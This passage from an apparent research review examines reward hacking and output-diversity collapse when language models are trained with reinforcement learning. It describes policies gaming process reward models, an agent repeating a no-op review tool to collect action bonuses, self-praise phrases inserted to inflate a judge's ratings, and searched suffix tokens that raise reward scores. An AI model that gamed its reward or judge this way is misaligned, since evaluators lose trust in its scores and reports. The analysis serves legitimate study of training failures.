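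To find out how much of the reward came from style, they reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it hadn't trained on. They meant to change the vocabulary and sentence structure while keeping every calculation and result. In one of the paper's examples, an instruction to compute the sum of three terms becomes one to add three numbers together. If the reward reflected only the reasoning, it should have stayed the same.

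| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this part to style and call the remaining 0.226 the content component. But the remainder can't come mainly from correct solutions, because accuracy on the training problems stayed at or below 4%. Some of it could come from partial progress, and some from features that rewording leaves in place, such as the number and order of the steps. The 43% is therefore an estimate of how much of the gain depended on wording, and the total share from format could be larger.

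It could also be too high if rewording lowers the score of any solution. The researchers could have checked this by also rewording the untrained policy's solutions. The closest available comparison comes from earlier in the study, when they reworded existing solutions without training a policy. The average score fell by 0.02 for a Skywork reward model and 0.01 for the Qwen one. Tiwari and colleagues concluded that both models largely ignore style.

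Those tests used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, but the policy trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which may be more sensitive to wording. Another experiment in the study supports this. The researchers searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added at the end. On eight held-out solutions, the tokens raised the smaller model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924, but the larger model's only from 0.320 to 0.377. The tokens that worked on the smaller model were typically connectives, such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and formatting marks.

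Training could also have moved the policy towards unusual text where style has more influence, as Gao and colleagues' account of over-optimisation would predict. Running the rewording test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with both ordinary and trained solutions, would distinguish between the two explanations.

The tests gave even less warning of collapse for the Qwen reward model. Rewording barely changed its scores, and the token search failed to raise them on held-out solutions, where they fell from 0.287 to 0.245. Yet this was the reward under which the policy collapsed completely. The token search could only add text to a solution that already contained a faulty step, and that step usually kept the minimum score low. A policy under training can omit both the faulty step and the rest of the solution.

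### An agent that only reviewed its work

A policy that acts through tools can end up repeating one action, rather than one sentence. In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO to make business presentations. The model had up to 35 turns and 14 tools for tasks such as searching the web, creating a slide and checking the deck. After 200 training steps, it completed 46 of 48 test presentations, and its average quality score had risen from 0.544 to 0.724. At step 300, it took two useful actions and then called `review_deck` on the empty deck for the remaining 33 turns. At step 1,000, it called `review_deck` on all 35 turns and made no slides.

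The reward for each turn was

(Q_new − Q_old) + action bonus,

where Q is the quality score of the deck. The bonus was 0.01 for a successful action and 0.1 for finishing the presentation, with a deduction of 0.02 for a failed action. Over a whole episode, the quality changes add up to the final score minus the initial one, so a tool that leaves the deck unchanged earns nothing from them. But the action bonus accumulates. The review tool reported success whatever the state of the deck, so 35 calls earned 35 × 0.01, or 0.35.

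The agent's loop earned less than it could have, since a deck of the quality reached at step 200 would have earned about 0.72 from the quality changes alone. The one-sentence answer to AIME problems, by contrast, had reached the highest possible reward. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam describe the loop as a local optimum, a policy that small changes make worse even though a very different one would earn more. Creating slides could fail, and the training reward deducted a full point for a failed call, while reviewing was always safe.

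They name three causes. The first is the 0.01 bonus for actions that achieve nothing. The second is the lack of a KL penalty (β was zero). GRPO limited the size of each update, but many small updates could still carry the policy far from its starting point. The third is that GRPO compared only two responses at a time. With two responses, its scaling always gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differ by a hundredth of a point or a whole point. An excellent slide therefore got no more credit than a harmless review when each was compared with a failed call.

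All three explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't rerun the training with any of the suspected causes fixed, so their relative importance is unknown. The first 200 steps produced a useful model under the same settings.

The average training reward did not reveal the collapse. It rose from about −0.95 at the start to −0.59 in steps 200–249 and about −0.1 after step 500, by which time the policy had collapsed. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam had also taken the wide spread of rewards at step 300 as a sign of varied behaviour. When they tested the model, they found that the spread came from remnants of the original model's behaviour and that successful calls to the review tool earned the highest rewards. Counting the calls to each tool would have shown the collapse directly.

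A video-editing agent in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) showed a milder form of this habit. The agent earned a process reward for inspecting the video, reasoning and reflecting. After update 30, that reward kept rising while the reward for the finished edit fell. The researchers suggest that the agent overused the rewarded behaviours and had too few turns left for the task. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. With this change, the agent averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 when trained only on the reward for the finished edit, so the process reward's lasting benefit was small.

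### Praise written for the judge

When a language model acts as the judge, a policy can raise its score by describing its own work favourably. The Qwen team saw this while training *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's action. For example, given a terminal command, it should produce the text that the terminal would display. A judge model rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

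The policy learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions that raised its ratings. Neither change made the predictions more accurate. A real program might print a success message, so this self-praise is harder to recognise than it would be in an essay.

The team used three countermeasures. For some of the data, a program checked the prediction and gave it either full marks or none, and the team combined this score with the judge's rating in a ratio of one to nine. The judge's instructions distinguished content that must match exactly from content that can vary, so praise in place of an exact value earned no credit. The training system extracted the predicted output before judging it, so any praise in the policy's private reasoning never reached the judge.

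The team reports that training with this combined reward converged stably, but doesn't report how common self-praise was before or after the countermeasures. The account is good evidence of format gaming through stock wording, but it doesn't establish that the policy's predictions had collapsed onto one template.

### How the reward shapes the template

The clearest evidence that the reward determines the template comes from studies in which changing the reward formula changed the template. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested several ways of turning judgements about steps into a reward. When the average step score supplied 40% of the reward and a verdict on the whole solution supplied 60%, the policy wrote more and more steps. Padding can raise the average, because one faulty step in five gives 0.8, while one in twenty gives 0.95. Under another formula, which had no penalty related to the number of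 steps, the policy wrote its whole solution as a single step. A third reward scored the entire response but did not constrain its format. The policy then failed the problem it was given, appended a different problem with a correct solution, and received the full score.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar contrast. When they added up the step scores instead of taking the minimum, the policy collapsed at training step 25. Steps that planned the solution scored better than steps that attempted it, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything. In another variant, the process reward was unchanged, but the baseline subtracted from it penalised responses with more steps. The policy then wrote one very long step, which shows that how advantages are calculated can also produce a template.

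| Reward | What raised it | Resulting template |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest step score (Tiwari and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues) | Avoiding any claim that could be wrong | An opening sentence, a stock greeting or nothing |
| Sum of step scores (Cheng and colleagues) | More steps of the kind that score well | Planning without a solution |
| Average step score plus a verdict (*ScalePRM*) | Extra steps | Ever longer lists of steps |
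| Last step's score (Tiwari and colleagues) | Sounding close to a correct answer | Elaborate but wrong reasoning |
| Bonus for each successful action (Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam) | A tool that cannot fail | The same review on every turn |
| Language-model judge (*Qwen-AgentWorld*) | Claims of success | Self-praise |
| Model of human preferences (Stiennon and colleagues) | Errors in the learned score | One misspelt complaint, adapted to each post |

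A developer could have predicted some of these templates by looking for the easiest response that earns full marks. When the reward is the minimum of the step scores, that is a short response with nothing to criticise, and when every successful action earns a bonus, it is an action that always succeeds. But nobody could have derived "thoghtwise" from the formula for a preference reward, because it came from the particular errors of one trained model.

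Even a template that developers can recognise may be hard to penalise. In one run that combined process rewards with known answers, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards. At step 361, long and highly repetitive responses began to pass the answer check, and within five updates the policy had collapsed. The researchers then withheld the correct-answer reward from responses that a measure of repeated text flagged. This helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the measure didn't detect.

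## Convergence on one strategy when the reward is correct

A model can also converge on one way of answering when its reward has no flaw to exploit. Models trained on verifiable rewards tend to settle on one format or method, usually while their accuracy rises. To find out what they lose, researchers compare how many problems a model solves in one attempt with how many it solves when allowed many attempts.

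### Success over many attempts

The measure for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. The true p is unknown, and putting the observed share of correct samples in its place gives a result that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows. Its unbiased estimator draws n samples, counts the c correct ones, and computes

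pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct one. Suppose that one of four samples is correct. Three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. The simpler formula gives 1 − 0.75², or 44%, because it allows for drawing the same failed sample twice. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds two conditions: the samples must be independent draws for the same prompt, and n should be reasonably large compared with k. When n equals k, the estimate for each problem can only be 0 or 1.

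An invented example shows how pass@1 can rise while pass@64 falls. A benchmark has two problems. Algebra solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second. Code solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 25%. Training makes the model use algebra more often but doesn't improve its skill at either method.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts using algebra | 80% | 99.9% |
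| Success rate on the first problem | 50% | 60% |
| Success rate on the second problem | 5% | 0.025% |
| Pass@1 | 27.5% | 30% |
| Pass@64 | 98% | 51% |

Pass@1 rises because algebra works more often across the two problems, but pass@64 falls because the model almost never uses the only method that solves the second one.

On a single problem, pass@k adds no information to pass@1, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) points out, since the model's success rate p determines both. The two can move in opposite directions only when averaged over several problems. A real fall in pass@64 therefore means the success rate has dropped on at least one problem. Pass@64 doesn't measure variety directly, because a model that solved every problem by the same method every time would still score 100%.

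### Models pretrained on recognisable formats

The pretraining data of most models is secret, so researchers can't tell where a format came from or how common it was. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on public mathematical text. They mixed in up to three sets of solved problems, each with its own format:

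- TinyGSM has 12.3 million solutions, each a Python function named `simple_math_problem()`.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million solutions, with Python code between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million solutions in ordinary language.

A script classified each response by looking for the function name or the tags, and counted anything else as text. The researchers then trained the models with PPO on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the format.

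By the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training questions), the 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets was writing almost nothing but TinyGSM code. Its largest gain in pass@1 came at the same time. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 answers rose by about five points, while pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training.

The format that became dominant depended on the pretraining mixture and model size. The multipliers in the table show how many times the mixture repeated OpenMathInstruct1.

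| Pretraining sets | Parameters | Winning format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 (4×) | 150M | TinyGSM | Rose |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 (8×) | 150M | OpenMathInstruct1 | Fell |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 (4×) | 1B | OpenMathInstruct1 | Ended above the 150M model's |
| All three | 150M | TinyGSM | Rose |
| All three | 1B | Ordinary language | Ended above the 150M model's |

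In the first row, the model converged on TinyGSM, although TinyGSM began with 28% of its responses and the most common format with 62%. In the second, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM was again more accurate, but the model converged on the other format. In the last row, it converged on ordinary language, which had started as the rarest format, even though TinyGSM had started as the most accurate. In most runs the model converged on the format that was most accurate before training, but neither starting accuracy nor starting share reliably predicts the outcome. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better at reasoning in words, while the smaller one depended on simple code.

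This convergence goes further than the exponential solution predicts. With a pass-or-fail reward and a weak KL penalty, each format's final share should be roughly proportional to its starting share times its accuracy. TinyGSM started at 28% and the other format at 62%, so TinyGSM would have to be 2.2 times as accurate to end with an equal share, and more than 40 times as accurate to reach 95% of their combined share. The feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe could explain the extra convergence, as could habits that carry over from one question to another.

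Convergence doesn't always mean that a policy has found what the reward favours. In the run in the second row, the checker scored every answer correctly, yet the policy settled on a format that earned less. This is probably a failure of optimisation. It isn't over-optimisation of a proxy, because accuracy was itself the reward, and accuracy fell on new questions of the same kind.

With a stronger KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001), the small model trained on all three sets still preferred TinyGSM but kept some answers in ordinary language. Its final pass@1 was similar, and its pass@64 stayed stable. Removing the penalty gave about the same results as 0.001. GRPO, however, converged on TinyGSM even at 0.01. Zhao and colleagues suspect the results differ because their version of PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, while their version of GRPO adds it to the loss.

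They also tried expert iteration, which collects a model's correct answers and fine-tunes the original model on them. After three rounds, the model had shifted only mildly towards one format, but it was also less accurate than with PPO. Starting from a model trained on eight passes through TinyGSM, PPO reached 60% on the GSM8K test questions, while expert iteration stayed below 45%.

Outputs narrowed even within a single format. The researchers pretrained one model on TinyGSM alone, and during PPO its outputs converged on one style of quotation mark around the problem statement. Quotation marks don't affect the answer, so a reward for correctness can standardise a feature that it doesn't measure. Someone who saw only the quotation mark counts might have suspected a biased reward.

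### How much narrowing comes before the reward

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) was an early controlled comparison of supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-n sampling. It found that RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning to inputs unlike the training data but produced less diverse outputs. Because RLHF uses a learned reward, the narrowing could have come from errors in the reward or from optimisation itself. A 2024 workshop paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured each training step and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect different kinds of diversity. The two kinds are variety in the model's next-token predictions and variety in its finished responses.

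Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the losses through Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released the training data and a checkpoint after each stage. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from 13 of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summarising, programming, mathematics and story writing, and applied four measures of diversity. The checkpoints belong to three lineages that share one pretrained base model:

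- Think learned to reason at length from 2.3 million examples written by two other models. It then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
- Instruct went through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million supervised examples came from a wider range of sources and contained no reasoning traces.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table shows how the average difference in meaning between responses to the same prompt changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

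| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining diversity | 38 | 34 |

Most of the narrowing in Think therefore happened before training used any reward. Comparing only the finished model with the base model would have made it easy to blame the reward. However, reinforcement learning did have some large effects that the averages hide. On GSM8K, it reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity.

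The two columns aren't independent, because the Instruct lineage started its supervised fine-tuning from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. Training on Instruct's broader data raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data, particularly Think's reliance on two teachers. That is plausible, but the two datasets differ in several other ways, and retraining a collapsed model may increase diversity whatever the data. Fine-tuning one copy of the base model on examples from two teachers and another on matched examples from ten would test the explanation directly.

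The reasoning format doesn't seem responsible. When the researchers made the Think models answer without reasoning first, diversity in the final answers hardly changed on most tasks, while accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18%. They didn't measure diversity in the reasoning, so the Think models might still reach the same answer in several ways.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but they also gained little accuracy. They scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. They may have kept so much diversity partly because training had barely changed their behaviour, so the result does not necessarily show that reinforcement learning alone does little harm to diversity.

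In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the MATH benchmark with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO and compared the resulting models at nearly equal accuracy. Answer entropy measures how widely a model's final answers to one question are spread.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@100 | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.1% | 62.0% | 2.45 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.4% | 66.0% | 0.85 |
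| GRPO | 63.5% | 73.9% | 1.35 |

Answer entropy falls when a model makes fewer mistakes, so the drop from 2.45 partly reflects better accuracy. But the two trained models were about equally accurate, and the GRPO model still gave more varied answers and solved more problems in 100 attempts than the model trained by imitation. A reward for correct answers can therefore narrow a model less than imitation does, and it can raise pass@k at a large k.

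### Training after the gains have stopped

Pass@k fell in other experiments on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that the fall comes mostly from training for too long on problems the model can already solve (*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 competition problems, with eight attempts at each problem per epoch and no KL penalty.

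Accuracy on new problems stopped improving after about five epochs. From then on, the success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, while pass@1 on a validation set stayed near 72%. On two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

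The explanation starts from how little pass@256 can gain on a problem that the model sometimes solves. A small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

k(1 − p)^(k − 1).

The rate at which pass@256 rises with p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 256 when p is zero, about 20 when p is 1%, and almost zero when p is one in eight. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is probably close to 100% already, so more training on that problem can't raise it much. But the training still makes the favoured solutions more probable and suppresses others, which may be needed for other problems. By the end of the run, problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts made up 64% of the training weight, up from 16%.

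Chen and colleagues overstate this when they treat any problem with one observed success as solved for pass@256. A problem with a true success rate of 0.1% occasionally yields a correct answer in eight attempts, but its pass@256 is only 23%. They also treat each problem separately, although training on one problem can help with another.

A direct test supports the researchers' main point. They trained separate models, each on only those problems with either zero, one, four or eight successes in eight attempts. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the starting model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates could lower it, and the decline grew with the success rate. With no successes to reinforce, the first model improved only by making failed attempts less likely.

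They also followed the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Part of this change is due to chance, because a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. Still, a falling average doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new, because losses can outweigh real gains.

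Stopping earlier prevents some of the loss. The next table shows results for a training method that gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones and for the researchers' own method, Bayesian boundary gating. Gating gives most of the weight to problems that the model hasn't solved in any of its eight attempts and skips those it solves often.

| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | MinervaMath pass@1 | MinervaMath pass@256 |
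|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| 5 epochs | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| 10 epochs | 37.3 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 78.3 |
| 20 epochs | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| 20 epochs with gating | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

Training for five epochs gave about four-fifths of the 20-epoch gain in pass@1 on both benchmarks, with about a quarter of the loss in pass@256 on OlympiadBench and half of it on MinervaMath. Gating avoided the loss but gave up one to two points of pass@1. Differences of less than a point mean little here, since the paper lists the same result as 74.6 in its main results and 73.7 in this table. Gating's most striking result was a rise in pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30.

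The checker also rewards format, because it looks for the final answer in a box and a model can gain accuracy by learning to put its answer there. Chen and colleagues therefore accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, and the starting model's scores rose on every benchmark. They conclude that part of the early gain from this kind of training comes from the model learning to better present answers it could already find.

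### New strategies from a correct reward

If training only made existing strategies more common, it could never produce a new one. This is difficult to test on public models because a strategy that looks new may have been in the pretraining data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial task in which they could classify every step.

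The task uses 20 letters and a set of rewriting rules. For example, a rule might expand b into dff, and the reverse step would contract dff into b. A small model learned single steps from long random chains of expansions and contractions. It then had to reduce a long word to one target letter within 256 tokens, and it earned a reward only if its steps followed the required notation and ended at the target. The harder problems were deliberately too long to solve one step at a time within this limit, so the model needed shortcuts. At the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the pretrained model solved none in 1,024 attempts per problem. After GRPO, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

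The model had learned to combine steps. If ae contracts to c, and bc contracts to a, then bae can go straight to a. The model had never been given this combined step as a rule. Invalid shortcuts could also have earned the reward, since it checked only the notation and the final letter, but GRPO kept them rare. Rejection fine-tuning, in which a model imitates its own successful responses, improved faster than GRPO at first, then levelled off and produced many more invalid steps. It copies everything in a successful response, including wrong steps that happened to do no harm, whereas GRPO also makes steps less likely if they are common in failed attempts at the same problem.

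The result held in a larger model. Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, then trained it with GRPO. They tested it on four levels of circuits that were too long to simplify one gate at a time, with 40 circuits per level. It solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts per circuit. Before GRPO, it had rarely solved any of them, even in 1,024 attempts. It also used one type of shortcut that no training problem had required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine cases.

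These experiments are strong evidence that a correct reward can produce strategies the starting model almost never used. They don't show that this will happen in ordinary training, because the length limit had made the familiar method fail. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the formats from pretraining could already earn the reward, and the models converged on one of them. A model that finds a new strategy can also still converge. In the letter task, combined steps overtook single ones about 12,500 updates into training, and by the end most of the combined steps repeated combinations the model had already found. The number of distinct strategies might have fallen while the model was learning to solve problems it had previously failed.

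### When narrowing helps and when it costs

Losing variety is a gain when the lost responses are wrong. To estimate how much of the loss was of this kind, Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in diversity among all responses with the fall among correct ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, less than 10% of the fall remained when they counted only correct programs. The figure was 38% on a second programming benchmark, 57–64% in mathematics, and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. So most of the narrowing on HumanEval came from removing errors, while on the instruction tasks most of it was lost variety among acceptable answers. The comparison is imperfect because measuring diversity among correct responses requires at least two per prompt, and the base model probably produces that many mainly on easier prompts.

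Less variety among correct answers does no harm if the user wants one answer and every method gives the same one. It matters more when a developer samples several answers to the same question. On GSM8K, taking a majority vote over 16 answers added 24 points to the base model's accuracy but only 0.4 to Think's. Users still gained overall, because Think scored 93% with a single attempt, compared with roughly 80% for the base model with voting.

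On algebra problems from MATH, Think with its reasoning switched off and an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both answered about 49% correctly. Voting added 7 points for Think and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct responses were twice as diverse. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity determines how much a model gains from repeated sampling. But voting counts only final answers, so different routes to the same answer can't help directly. A more likely explanation is that Think gave the same answer to a problem nearly every time, right or wrong, so voting could correct few of its errors. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

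The better model for programming can depend on the number of attempts. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of tasks in one attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%. A developer who can test several programs and keep one that passes might prefer Instruct, while someone who will use the first program would prefer Think.

In creative writing, the same training can improve individual stories but make them less varied, and no choice of k resolves that trade-off. A language-model judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, yet the effective number of different stories in 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Judging each story separately doesn't detect this repetition. The trained models are better for someone who asks for one story, but a publisher that commissions a hundred from the same prompt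 would notice the repetition.

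## Statistics that show a narrowing of format and content

Researchers check whether training has narrowed a model's answers by sampling responses from the reference policy and the trained policy, using the same prompts and settings, and comparing the two sets. A script can count most formatting features, but variety in content is harder to measure because researchers must first decide when two responses count as different.

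### Counting features of format

The simplest statistics are the mean and spread of response length, and the share of responses that contain lists, headings, bold text or emojis. Spread usually means the standard deviation, which can change while the mean stays the same. If half of a model's answers have 100 tokens and half have 900, the mean is 500 and the standard deviation is 400. If every answer later has 500 tokens, the mean is still 500 but the standard deviation is zero.

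Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, describe a detailed method for counting markup. They parse each response as Markdown, the plain-text notation that produces headings and bold text, and record whether it contains a heading, a list or emphasis. They use pattern matching to find bullet points that the parser misses. They also measure density, such as the number of emphasised passages per 100 words. Once nearly every answer contains a list, the share of answers with lists can't rise much further, but density can still show whether answers are gaining bullet points.

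Stock openings and closings are harder to count with a script, since "Sure" can also begin an ordinary sentence. Qiu and colleagues used a language model to flag responses that opened with a pleasantry or closed with an offer of more help. Such a classifier makes errors, so researchers need to check a sample of its labels by hand.

Detecting a small change in the share of responses with a given feature requires many responses. A developer needs about 1,100 independent responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%. Responses to the same prompt tend to have the same format, so a thousand samples from ten prompts provide much less information than one sample from each of a thousand prompts.

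Researchers can compare the frequency of single words with a reference model's in the same way, as OpenAI did with "goblin" across releases. A rare word's frequency can rise sharply by chance. Suppose a word appears twice in the reference model's responses and six times in an equally large sample from the trained model. Its frequency has tripled, but if the true rates were equal, the trained model would still produce at least six of the eight uses about 14% of the time. A test that wrongly flags one word in a thousand would flag about 50 by chance when searching a vocabulary of 50,000, so researchers should check any word found this way on fresh responses.

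The Jensen–Shannon divergence can also summarise the difference between two models' word frequencies in a single number. It averages the KL divergence of each distribution from the midpoint between them. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) shows that estimates of such measures are biased, by an amount that depends on the lengths of both texts and generally shrinks as they grow. Even two samples from the same model will have a divergence above zero, so comparing two halves of the reference policy's responses gives a baseline.

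### Length spread as an early sign

One recent experiment with test-time reinforcement learning suggests that the spread of response length can fall before performance does. This method trains a model on questions without known answers by sampling many responses to each question and rewarding those that give the most common answer.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way on mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, pass@16 fell from 35.5% to 14.9%, while pass@1 barely changed. They also compared two runs that both optimised pass@k, one using true answers and the other using majority answers. Early in training, the standard deviation of response length was similar in both runs. Later it stayed between 800 and 1,500 tokens with true answers but dropped to between 400 and 650 with majority answers. This drop happened before pass@k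 fell.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut in which a response could earn full reward by matching the majority answer, whether or not that answer was right. The model already gave consistent answers to some questions, and training kept reinforcing those answers until the responses became short templates.

To prevent the shrinkage, they rewarded unusual lengths on questions where at least 60% of the responses agreed. Each response that matched the majority received a bonus of

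0.05 · min(|length − mean| / standard deviation, 2),

where the mean and standard deviation come from the matching responses. Without this bonus, the average response shrank to about 1,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 600–800. With it, the average grew to 1,500–2,500 tokens and the standard deviation to 1,200–1,400. Pass@16 on AIME 2025 was 47.0% with the bonus and 32.4% without it.

These figures support a link between length and exploration, but they don't establish that the answers became more uniform. The standard deviation was roughly 0.6 to 0.8 times the mean with or without the bonus, so much of the lost spread may reflect shorter answers. Counting the distinct methods in the responses would better test whether the model had adopted templates. Rewarding length spread also makes it less useful as a warning sign, because a policy can earn the bonus by padding some answers and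 cutting others short.

### The entropy of format categories

Counting lists and headings separately doesn't show how evenly a model divides its answers between formats. For that, researchers can put each response in exactly one category and calculate the Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of responses in category i. Entropy is zero bits when every response has the same format and 2 bits when four formats are equally common. In an invented example, a developer classifies 100 responses from before training and 100 from after it.

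| Format | Share before | Entropy term (bits) | Share after | Entropy term (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 50% | 0.500 | 4% | 0.186 |
| List | 25% | 0.500 | 90% | 0.137 |
| Headed text | 15% | 0.411 | 5% | 0.216 |
| Table | 10% | 0.332 | 1% | 0.066 |
| Total | 100% | 1.743 | 100% | 0.605 |

Entropy falls from 1.74 to 0.61 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of formats, which falls from 3.3 to 1.5. An effective number of 3 means the responses are as varied as if they were split equally among three formats.

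Entropy doesn't depend on which format is dominant. If a model switched from 90% prose to 90% lists, and the remaining 10% was split into shares of the same sizes as before, its entropy would stay the same even though most of its answers had changed. The KL divergence between the two sets of shares does reflect the switch. In the table's example, it is 1.4 bits, or about 1 nat, so the whole change of format could occur at a small total KL divergence.

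Pooling responses across prompts can also hide a collapse. If a model answers half of its prompts only in prose and the other half only in lists, the pooled entropy is 1 bit, but the entropy within each prompt is zero. The difference is the mutual information between prompt and format, which is one measure of prompt dependence.

The effective number needs to be read alongside the share of the most common category. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, yet the effective number of comparisons was 6.23. Some responses offered several metaphors, and each one counted. Among the 617 responses that offered a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86 and the river's share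 was 85.1%. Here, an effective number near 2 reflects one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, although two equally common metaphors would give a similar value.

Small samples make entropy look too low because they miss rare categories. With four formats, the error is roughly 0.02 bits for 100 responses and 0.2 bits for 10. The error is much larger with hundreds of possible categories, as there may be for ideas or strategies.

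### Repeated wording

Measures of wording usually count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of responses divided by the total number of n-grams. Self-BLEU applies BLEU, a score for machine translation, to the model's own responses:

self-BLEU = average over i of BLEU(yᵢ, other responses).

BLEU measures the share of a response's n-grams that also occur in a comparison text. It combines the shares for each n, usually from 1 to 4, as a geometric mean and penalises short responses. Repetition raises self-BLEU and lowers distinct-n. Neither measure detects paraphrase, so a model could repeat one idea in different words and appear varied.

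Length distorts distinct-n badly because a text introduces new words more slowly as it continues. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) gives an example from human writing. It sums distinct-n for n from 1 to 4, so the maximum score is 4. Full news articles averaging 452 words scored 2.64, while the first three sentences of the same articles, averaging 76 words, scored 3.04. A reward that lengthens answers will therefore tend to lower distinct-n even if the model's choice of words hasn't otherwise changed.

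*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) finds a roughly linear fall with length in several collections of dialogue. Its correction divides the number of distinct words by the number expected from random draws:

adjusted distinct-1 = distinct words / (V · [1 − (1 − 1/V)^C]),

where V is the size of the vocabulary and C is the total number of words. This score stayed fairly stable as the samples grew longer. Another solution is to cut all responses to the same length, but that discards the endings, where a format habit such as a bold summary may appear.

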